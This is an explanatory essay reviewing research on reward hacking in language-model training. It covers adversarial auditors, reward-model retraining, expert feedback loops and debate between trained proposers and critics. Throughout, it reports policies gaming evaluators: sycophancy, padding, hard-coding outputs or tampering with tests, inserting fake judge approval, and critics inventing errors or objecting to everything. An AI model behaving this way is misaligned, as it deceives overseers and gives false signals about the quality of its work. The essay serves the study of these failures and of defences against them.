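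Another possibility is to play the game on problems with known answers and hope that the model also writes checkable solutions on other tasks. Kirchner and colleagues expected that training on a varied set of tasks could help, but they used a single dataset and did not test whether legibility transfers. Reward models alone may not preserve legibility. The open-source ones that Roytburg and colleagues examined did not reliably score reasoning higher when it was more useful to weaker models.

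## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Kirchner and colleagues kept their verifier hard to fool by retraining it each round on the sneaky prover's latest errors. Developers can try this with an ordinary reward model, without a critic or an answer key. They look for answers that score too highly, train the reward model to score them lower, and then continue or restart the policy's training. Finding those answers is hard because a high score looks the same whether or not the answer deserves it.

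### An attacker and an auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models to find errors in a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write answers the reward model overrates. The Auditor is a small classifier that learns to recognise those answers from the roughly 4,000 numbers that the reward model's last layer uses to compute the score, rather than from the text.

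The Auditor outputs a probability A that an answer is genuine, and the Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, less a penalty for drifting from its starting point. An answer with A = 0.9 loses almost nothing, while one with A = 0.01 loses 2.3 points. The Hacker has to find high-scoring answers that the current Auditor rates as likely to be genuine, and the Auditor trains on the answers the Hacker finds.

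Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the team needed a way to pick out the exploits without asking people. For each prompt, they had an answer that people had preferred and one that people had rejected. They computed

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's internal representation, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 7, so that G = 2. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does (C = 0.9), S is only 0.2. If it differs in some other way (C = 0.1), S is 1.8, and the Auditor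 learns to treat it as an exploit.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A², or by A³ for code. Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average A of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. Squaring these averages leaves a genuine answer with about 79% of its reward and an exploit with about 4%.

The team tested the method on three known exploits: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming programming tasks by hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and results for the two Qwen and Llama-2 models were similar.

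| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a stronger penalty on drift | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With Adv-RM, an earlier adversarial method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
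| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM retrains a reward model on answers that several reward models score differently, so it misses exploits that fool all of them. The retrained reward model in the next row is the most useful comparison, because it learned from the same Hacker as the Auditor but still left much more gaming. Beigi and colleagues say this is because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get round, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. That explanation is doubtful, because a retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor is frozen while the policy trains. The Auditor more likely did better because it had already been updated many times against a Hacker that was trying to evade it.

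Access to the internal representation probably helped as well. On 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, judging from the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, a smaller gap than the Auditor's. However, the genuine answers came from the same pool as the Auditor's positive examples, and its negative examples all came from the Hacker. Some of the Auditor's success may come from recognising who wrote an answer.

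The Auditor's reported error rates were between 4% and 9% in each category, but its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit) averaged only 0.82. Error rates that low imply an AUC above 0.85, so the two figures must come from different sets of answers.

### Exploits the auditor had not trained on

Both attack and defence carried over between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one on sycophancy raised the rate at which it gamed code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

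The Auditor's transfer was less even. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padding, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62 (guessing would give 0.5). The effect on policies followed the same pattern. Training with the sycophancy Auditor cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178 but reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Training with an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

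An Auditor can catch some exploits it has never seen, provided they resemble ones it has. Sycophancy and padding both please a reader and seem to leave similar traces in the reward model, whereas tampering with a test is a different kind of behaviour.

### Damaged text

A cheaper source of errors is text that someone has deliberately spoiled. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from the observation that an answer should not score higher after damage. They scramble characters and words, swap in tokens that the model's gradients suggest will raise the score, or insert an unrelated sentence. If the damaged version outscores the original, the reward model pays a penalty of

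max(0, damaged score − original score)²

The experimenters introduced the damage themselves, so nobody has to label anything. Another technique adds small disturbances to the model's internal representation of each token. All of this happens before any policy is trained, so the method uses no information about which exploits a particular policy will learn.

Training against one kind of text change did not reliably protect against another. Training on inserted sentences also helped reward models resist swapped words, but it could make rerankers, which sort search results, slightly easier to fool with swaps. Combining the techniques generally gave the broadest protection. Without such training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Among three existing Skywork reward models that had none, as far as the team knew, the one with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than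 those with 1 or 8 billion.

Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama policies on ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. When Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers from the 8-billion-parameter policies, it picked the policy trained on the medium-strength adversarially trained reward model 46% of the time and the other policy 40% to 43% of the time, depending on the drift penalty. The rest were ties. The policies trained on adversarially trained reward models also drifted less from their starting point.

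This is weak evidence that reward hacking had decreased. The judge also preferred the policy from the ordinary reward model to the original Llama, so there is no sign that the ordinary run went wrong. There is also no independent check of correctness. About 42% of the evaluation prompts came from Arena-Hard, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' essay-refusing policy had fooled GPT-4.1.

### Comments on the policy's latest answers

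The most direct source of information for retraining the reward model is someone who reads what the policy is writing now. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a training loop that uses such a reader. The policy trains against a proxy reward model for a while, an expert comments on and scores a sample of its latest answers, the proxy learns from those comments, and training resumes. In the experiments, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned experiments in AI alignment.

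For comparison, the team trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. Training against an unmodified proxy achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall. For stories, the team recovered the whole gain by fine-tuning the proxy on 20,000 comments, then on 10,000 more after every 800 training steps. Starting with 3,000 comments and adding 1,500 every 500 steps recovered about 80%. For plans, a similarly light schedule recovered the whole gain.

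Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt worked much less well. Rubrics recovered about 35% of the gain, nearly all of it before the first update. Once a policy had trained against the proxy, new instructions did little to correct the proxy's judgement.

The comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only to predict the expert's score, on as much data as the largest run, agreed closely with the expert after each update, but each time the policy began to over-optimise against it within 200 steps. A proxy trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. Ye and Benton did not test why, but the reasons for a low score may apply to new answers more readily than the score does.

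They also restarted training from the original policy, using the proxies saved after successive updates. All of these proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original policy's. The first proxy had seen only such answers and did not recover the full gain. The second and third did, but they had seen more comments in total as well as later answers, so the experiment does not show which of the two was responsible. It does show again that agreement on early answers is a poor guide to how long a reward model will stay reliable as the policy trains against it.

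Timing matters too, because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. In the prompt-based runs, the team spent most of their expert budget on checking for it and choosing between candidate proxies. If people took the expert's place and each comment took the 50 minutes that CriticGPT's human reviewers spent on a piece of code, the first 3,000 comments alone would take 2,500 hours.

### Why updating both at once can fail

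Updating the evaluator after every change in the policy can stop the policy from learning. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their policy plays chords to accompany a live melody. When they rewarded it only for harmony, with some rules against invalid or repetitive output, it settled on a few safe chords. They added a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in existing songs, and rewarded the policy for sequences the discriminator classified as real.

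If D is the discriminator's probability that a sequence is real, this extra reward is −log(1 − D). Take two sequences, one slightly more natural than the other. A discriminator that is still unsure might give them D = 0.6 and D = 0.5, so the better one earns 0.22 more. A discriminator that has improved much faster than the policy might give them 0.02 and 0.01, and the difference shrinks to 0.01. The policy then earns almost no reward for either sequence and gets little signal about which was better. Updating the evaluator also changes what earns reward, so an improvement that earned reward before the update may no longer do so.

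Wu and colleagues therefore keep the discriminator fixed for most of training. During a warm-up of 200 policy updates, they update it once every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the policy has learned to get past it, which they judge by whether the average reward it gives over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0 (a D of about 0.63). In a run of 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator 40 times during the warm-up and 27 times afterwards.

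With the discriminator, a measure of chord variety rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the original songs' 27.9, and harmony improved slightly. Twelve experienced musicians also found that the system adapted faster than an earlier one without a discriminator, and they felt more in control, though the two systems differed in other ways. These comparisons support using a discriminator, but they don't isolate the effect of keeping it fixed.

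Beigi and colleagues use almost the same schedule for their Auditor, and they did test alternatives. With one Auditor update for every five Hacker updates, the final policy gamed 18.4% of code problems. Updating the Auditor after every three Hacker updates raised this to 24.1%, updating it after every ten raised it to 22.2%, and skipping the warm-up raised it to 25.5%. An evaluator can therefore change too quickly or too slowly, although the differences are modest and reported without error bars.

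They also found that the Auditor needs to keep training on old exploits. The team stored up to 1,000 past answers that had fooled it and mixed them into later training. When the limit was 250, gaming rose to 25.0%. An evaluator that trains only on the latest exploit may forget the previous one, and the policy can then use it again.

While the evaluator is fixed, the policy can exploit it. A retraining trigger based on an average could also miss a rare exploit, because the average hardly changes if 4% of answers use a trick that always works.

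Updating the evaluator also does not guarantee that it covers every weakness. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules against invalid output, the policy earned reward for malformed chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still learning from the policy's output.

### How large the evaluator needs to be

A small evaluator takes less compute to retrain, but it may learn the wrong thing. *TraceForge* (Wang, October 2026) describes training one model to write reasoning in the style of the Qwen models and another to tell this imitation from real Qwen reasoning. Wang calls the second model a critic, but it gives only a probability and writes no comments. He had assumed it could be smaller than the first model, but within a few hundred steps it had learned shortcuts. It did well on held-out examples, yet gave the first model nothing to learn from. He concluded that the evaluator had to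 be at least as large as the model it judged.

That is one paragraph by an independent researcher, and it gives no model sizes or scores. The evaluator judged whether reasoning looked authentic, a task with many superficial clues, rather than whether it was correct.

Other results don't fit a simple rule about size. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, while one as large as the prover did not. They had correctness labels, which may have made shortcuts less rewarding. The Auditor has only 25 to 50 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the policies, but it works on representations computed by a much larger reward model, so the evaluator as a whole is not small. The Auditor did worse with 5 to 10 million parameters, reaching an AUC of 0.65 to 0.76. It needed 25 million to detect padding and 50 million to detect code gaming, and increasing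 its size to 85 million helped little.

Wang's failure suggests that early on, developers need to check both an evaluator's accuracy on held-out examples and the progress of the policy trained against it, because the accuracy can look fine while the policy makes no progress.

### Whether the next exploit costs more

Retraining covers only errors that someone has found and labelled. The Auditor, for example, transfers poorly to and from code gaming. In the work on evolving penalties, after a reward model was retrained on one policy's exploits, the next policy mostly found new ones.

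Defenders of retraining can argue that it needn't remove every exploit. If each round makes the next exploit harder to find, training might end before the policy finds one, or good answers might be easier to learn. In the selection model, though, making a flaw rarer only delays it. Retraining stops the flaw only if it pushes the flaw's acceptance rate below that of correct answers.

The most direct measurement of how many edits an attack takes comes from Tamber and colleagues. They took answers that people had rejected and edited them step by step until the reward model scored them above the preferred answer. They gave up after 512 edits and counted each failure as 512.

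| Kind of edit | Success, ordinary reward model | Success, adversarially trained | Average edits, ordinary | Average edits, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible words proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The effort needed for an attack nearly tripled for the two kinds of edit that the reward model was trained on. For plausible word swaps, which it was not trained on, the effort rose by about 70%, and almost every attack still succeeded. These swaps produce the most readable text of the three kinds of edit, so they are probably the closest to what a policy would write. The team also warns that a smaller search budget makes a model look much safer than it is. Editing individual answers also differs from training a policy, because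 a policy that learns one trick can use it in thousands of answers with no further effort.

Kirchner and colleagues came closer to measuring the effort that matters by counting the training steps an attacker needed to beat each new verifier. That number generally rose, but their verifiers learned from known answers. Beigi and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to classify which programs gamed the tests, and used hidden tests only to count how many problems the policies solved. They did not report training a fresh Hacker against the finished Auditor, which would have shown how much harder it had become to find the next exploit. Ye and Benton's later proxies withstood more training, but only as measured by the expert model's own scores. When they trained directly on those scores for long enough, the policy's output lost its variety, and they had to choose by hand where to stop.

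Even complete success on this measure would not remove the blind spots of AI-assisted raters. Each method that corrects a reward model uses an earlier judgement as its standard, either the answer people preferred or an expert's comment. Suppose a critic overlooks a flaw and raters therefore prefer answers that contain it. The Hacker's flawed answers would then resemble the preferred ones, C would be high, and the Auditor would learn to accept them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the preference data may need a different remedy. New ratings from the same raters with the same critic would not fix these errors, because the reward model would only learn to predict the raters' mistake more accurately.

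## Training the critic together with the policy at Google DeepMind

If a critic's omissions lead raters to prefer flawed answers, developers have to change the critic as well as the reward model. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in work published in August 2026. They trained one language model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions, and a weaker model judged the result. Because the problems had known answers, the team could tell when the policy was fooling the judge.

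### How a debate becomes a reward

The model in training belongs to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and plays two roles with the same weights, a proposer and a critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is weaker and stays frozen throughout. A debate about a competition problem has three steps:

1. The proposer reasons in a hidden section and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in a hidden section of its own and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
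3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, reasons step by step and names a winner. Its instructions are to choose the proposer if the final answer is correct and the critic if it isn't.

Neither the judge nor the other player sees the hidden reasoning. The critic can therefore work on a problem at length while the judge reads only a few sentences.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is the fraction of votes it wins, and the critic's is the remainder, so if six votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, one player gains only what the other loses. A critic that withholds an objection that would have won it two votes loses 0.25. This discourages the two roles from cooperating against the judge, although the team warns that models that were already misaligned might collude anyway.

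In each round of training, the program picks one turn at random for a given problem, generates any earlier turns once, and samples several versions of the chosen turn. It continues each version until it reaches a verdict, then updates the model only on those versions. When the chosen turn is the critique, the model learns which of several attacks on the same solution won the most votes.

These rewards don't depend on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues ultimately want to use debate for tasks without a key, such as open-ended research, but chose mathematics so they could measure the judge's errors. For comparison, they trained one model of the same kind on verdicts the judge gave without a critic, and another directly on the answer key.

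After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first solution from the debate. The team therefore allows the critic to argue against a correct solution, or even lie, as long as this pressure on the proposer leads to better solutions.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and TN the wrong answers it rejects. Then

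MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. In the following invented example, a policy gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, and the judge votes once on each.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 57 | 74 |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 | 1 |
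| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 23 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 19 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Judge's accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| MCC | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The late judge accepts nearly everything, but its accuracy hasn't changed, because most of what it accepts happens to be correct. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) reveals this problem because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four categories of the confusion matrix. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the other, as Chicco and Jurman (2020) explain in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

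The MCC is above zero exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. But a rare exploit may barely change it, and it also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.71 if 60% of answers are correct and 0.56 if 90% are. A falling MCC is therefore a sign of hacking mainly when the reward is rising and the policy's accuracy is flat or falling.

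When the judge worked alone, its reward kept rising but its MCC dropped, and the policy's accuracy soon peaked and then declined. With a co-trained critic, the judge's MCC held up, and the policy's accuracy rose until it levelled off about 40% of the way through training.

### Two points of accuracy

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
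| Judge with co-trained critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raises peak accuracy from 72.6% to 77.3%, a gain of 4.7 points. Adding a critic raises it to 74.7%, a gain of 2.1 points. The team's headline figure, that debate recovers about 45% of the gap, is the ratio of 2.1 to 4.7.

The figure is a ratio of two small differences, so a small change in either can shift it considerably. If the debate runs had peaked one point lower, it would have been 23%. There was only one run with the answer key. The four debate runs used different word limits or prompts, and the team pooled them after checking that they behaved similarly. The team also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, and acknowledges that this makes its comparison look more certain than it is.

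The more useful result is that with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so stopping late did much less harm than in judge-only runs. The team needed the answer key to find each run's best moment and get the 72.6%. A developer training on essays or research plans has no answer key, would see the judge's reward still rising, and would probably train well past that moment. The two-point gap therefore understates debate's advantage, since it compares debate with a judge-only run stopped at exactly the right time.

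In debate, both players can keep changing while their win rates stay level, so a steady reward could hide large changes. The policy might even cycle back to old exploits that the critic no longer caught. To check, the team matched saved copies of each player against slightly earlier and later copies of the other. The policy seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and the matches showed no clear cycling.

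### What the policy learned

Without a critic, the policy learned to include fake commentary from the judge or the opponent in its solutions. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge often just repeated the solution's steps.

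In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions having typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The policy assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of remaining letters from 1 to 7, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed. Including those cases gives 704. After the error, the policy's solution continues with imagined approval from the critic and the judge. The real judge accepted 128.

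A trick like this works on almost any problem, unlike a mathematical technique, which helps with only some. The team saw signs of this when they cut the training set to a fifth of its size. Training against the answer key then produced a wide gap between rewards on familiar and new problems. Training against the judge produced a much smaller gap, apparently because ways of convincing the judge carry over easily to new problems. If so, a few problems on which a judge is easy to fool could affect a policy's behaviour on all the others.

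With a co-trained critic, the impersonation and similar tricks did not become established, though the proposer still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Some critiques worked as intended. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression. It found a lower bound for an intermediate quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. Within 100 words, the critic pointed out that at that value, an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the proposer.

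Other critiques were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. They rarely won a majority, but one vote in eight still gives a reward of 0.125, while confirming that a solution is correct usually gives none. Most runs instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. Prompting it to attack from the start led to the same behaviour.

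Rewards also overrode a prompt telling the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. The proposer followed the prompt at first, but training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak in each set-up. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to train away than a learned habit.

### Frozen critics and other cheaper methods

Debate took more training steps to reach its peak than training with the judge alone. Using the same weights for the proposer and the critic may also cause the proposer's learning to interfere with the critic's, but separate weights would double the memory required. It therefore matters whether a method that needs less compute or memory works.

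Two methods without a critic did worse than the plain judge. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions to the same problem, much as human raters do in ordinary RLHF. The policy hacked this faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The team suspects that following the format left less capacity for the mathematics.

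In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also kept the critics frozen while training the policy. The policy did no better than with the judge alone, and they conclude that training the critic together with the policy is essential.

This result bears most directly on AI-assisted raters. A finished critic built to help raters, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, is in effect frozen unless developers keep updating it. The selection model could explain the result simply: a frozen critic keeps its blind spots, whereas a critic earning 1 − r is rewarded for finding whatever currently gets past the judge.

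However, the only evidence for this conclusion is one sentence, which reports that runs with frozen critics and runs that allowed draws performed similarly to or worse than the judge alone. It doesn't give separate results for the two kinds of run. The appendices contain learning curves for the two methods without a critic, but no figures for frozen critics.

A frozen critic might fail for more than one reason. A co-trained critic keeps up with the proposer, but it has also practiced persuading this particular judge, which an off-the-shelf critic has not. Early in the debate runs, the critic often conceded. A frozen critic might have kept conceding throughout, and a judge that trusted those concessions would have been easier to fool than a judge with no critic. In that case the critic would have needed training, but perhaps not at the same time as the policy.

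Researchers could separate these explanations by freezing the critic from the end of a debate run and training a fresh proposer against it. Matches between saved copies suggest that the critic stopped improving a quarter of the way through the run, yet the judge's verdicts remained reliable long afterwards, so perhaps a critic frozen at that point would have kept them reliable. Or the critic may have gone on adjusting to the proposer without becoming stronger overall, in which case freezing it would have let the proposer learn to evade it.

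Independent evidence from code generation suggests that adaptation itself matters. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic chooses what to test in a program and an external validator checks the critic's claim. The policy levelled off at 92.1% of problems solved on the first attempt with a static critic, compared with 93.3% with a co-trained one. The static critic's tests had dwindled to small variations on earlier ones, and the policy avoided detection by simplifying or cutting its output instead of fixing bugs. This is a clear case of evasion, but the difference in score was only 1.2 points, and the validator kept false objections from counting, a safeguard that DeepMind's judge did not have. Other researchers, however, have had good results with a fixed critic.

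### Limits on the critic's length

Co-training can also teach the critic to fool the judge. When DeepMind's team did not limit the length of critiques, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing long ones. It soon won most debates, and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

If a critic wins seven votes out of eight whether or not the solution is correct, every solution earns 0.125 and training does not favour the correct ones. Wu and colleagues avoided a similar problem by updating their discriminator less often. Kenton and colleagues instead restricted what their critic could write.

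They attribute the critic's advantage to going second. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. This advantage is partly intended, since a solution should earn a high reward only if it withstands a determined opponent. But the attacks often had no substance. Even with word limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and claimed that the judge had to rule against a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

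Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced, with similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The team did not find a safe limit above 150. They think that in debate training with current models, the players will by default hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Another group saw the same failure in its debate runs.

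The drawback is that a word limit restricts good critiques as well as bad ones. A sign error takes one sentence to report, but a gap in a long proof may take several paragraphs to explain to a weaker reader. If the explanation doesn't fit, the reader can miss the flaw even though the critic found it. Training would then favor proposer errors that take longer to explain. The team did not sort the remaining errors in a way that would show whether this happened.

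### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

In another set of runs, the team weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. Compared with the ordinary judge, the policy hacked it faster and a critic helped less.

Adding a third turn, in which the proposer answers the critique, closed much of the gap. The judge's MCC was most stable with the solution, critique and reply, less stable without the reply, and least stable with the solution alone. Accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, training against the handicapped judge nearly matched the accuracy the ordinary judge had achieved with only a critique. In preliminary runs, the reply did not help the ordinary judge.

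The MCC fell at about the same rate in both of those better cases, the handicapped judge with a reply and the ordinary judge without one, though it started lower for the handicapped judge. The team suggests that the rate of decline may therefore matter more for accuracy than the starting level. This would fit the earlier evidence that a judge's agreement with trusted labels before training poorly predicts how well the judge holds up during training.

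The debates themselves were less reassuring. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the handicapped judge was easily swayed. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Still, the judge paid more attention to mathematical details when there was a reply, perhaps because it rechecks the text after a flat denial of a made-up quotation.

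*When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, in debates without training, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the replies made almost no difference. It explicitly left open whether replies might be useful in training. DeepMind's runs suggest that replies can be useful there when the judge is weak enough for the critic to bluff it.

### Finding an error and convincing the judge

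The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, so the team checked whether the model had reached the limit of its ability to find errors. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. In one version, the critic had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it had to persuade the frozen judge to reach the right verdict by defending correct solutions and refuting wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

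The model could therefore recognise many errors but could not get the judge to act on them. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its initial assessment, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from, and the team doesn't know which. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap between the flaws a model could detect and those it could usefully describe. Here the problem may instead be the judge, in which case a critic that was better at finding errors would not remove the blind spot.

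In ordinary debate, the critic has an easier job because it only argues that a solution is wrong. For the same reason, it may gain more from learning which false objections the judge believes than from learning to explain real errors. This could be one reason accuracy leveled off below the answer key's 77.3%, but Kenton and colleagues say they can't explain the plateau.

### A model as judge, and problems with known answers

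Scoring only the final answer made the judge's task harder. A solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number, so a judge that found a fault still had to work out the answer itself. Rejecting the solution for the bad step would have been much easier. Debate might do better where developers also care about the reasoning. But when a question has no definite answer, it may be much harder for a judge to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

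The team suggests studying such questions by training with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. The policy might fool that judge too, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so people would also have to read the answers.

The judge also came from the same model family as the policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that this is realistic because they expect current models to judge the training of the next generation while people design the rules and audit the results. The judge is less realistic as a stand-in for human raters. Debate may have suppressed some exploits that human raters would never have rewarded, such as a solution that includes praise for itself, and collecting eight careful human votes on each of many thousands of debates would be infeasible.

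*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the DeepMind result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a judge alone, but still describes judge exploitation as an open problem. Its title suggests that a critic could help people more than it would help a judge like Flash Lite. But a critic co-trained with human raters would also learn from their votes which false objections people believe.

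## When the trained critic misleads the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematics at about the same time as Google DeepMind, but without DeepMind's tight word limits. Their proposer kept getting better at the problems, while their critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct played both proposer and critic. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a public collection of competition math. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta, or the Qwen model itself. In the two-turn protocol, the proposer writes a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn protocol adds a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. For comparison, the team trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the known answers.

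### Better answers and worse verdicts

The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate protocols ended with accuracy between that of the judge-only run and that of the run on known answers. With the Qwen judge, all the runs ended close together. The Qwen judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

The team also measured the judge's accuracy, which is how often it accepted a correct solution or rejected a wrong one. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

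The transcripts show why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not anything was wrong with it. It typically called the solution incomplete or said it fell short of a proof. In the four-turn protocol, it often first agreed that the solution looked correct, then reversed itself in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer.

These results come from a single random seed, although a run of 100 steps cost only about $250. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than the judge-only prompts and did not train against a frozen critic, so the gain over the judge-only run doesn't show that training the critic helped. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. Some of the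 rise in accuracy may therefore come from the proposer learning to finish within the limit, and even a poor judge can tell when a solution is incomplete.

Still, DeepMind saw a similar case on harder problems. In one run with the handicapped judge, the team prompted both players to mislead. The proposer soon stopped following the instruction, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge continued to accept as real. The judge's verdicts were less reliable than in ordinary debate, yet the proposer reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

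Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had earlier found, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that training debaters made a model judge more accurate on questions about long texts. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy. Each debater was assigned one of two possible answers. Perhaps harsh language did less damage in these debates because the judge had to choose one answer and couldn't reject whatever it was shown.

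### Why the critic objects to everything

As in DeepMind's setup, the critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution. It is not penalized when a false objection fails, so it does best by always objecting, even if it is instructed to be honest.

A critic that speaks last gains more from false objections, because the proposer has no chance to expose them. Speaking last also explains the early concession. Agreeing at first leaves the proposer with no objection to rebut, and it doesn't hurt the critic if the judge decides after the final statement.

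Judges can be easy to sway even before anyone trains the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the judge's recall (normally the share of correct answers it accepts) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions that a critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which may explain part of the drop, but the post concludes that judges are probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. The accompanying paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), found that some judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement when they should have verified it.

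### Learning from a judge that rejects most answers

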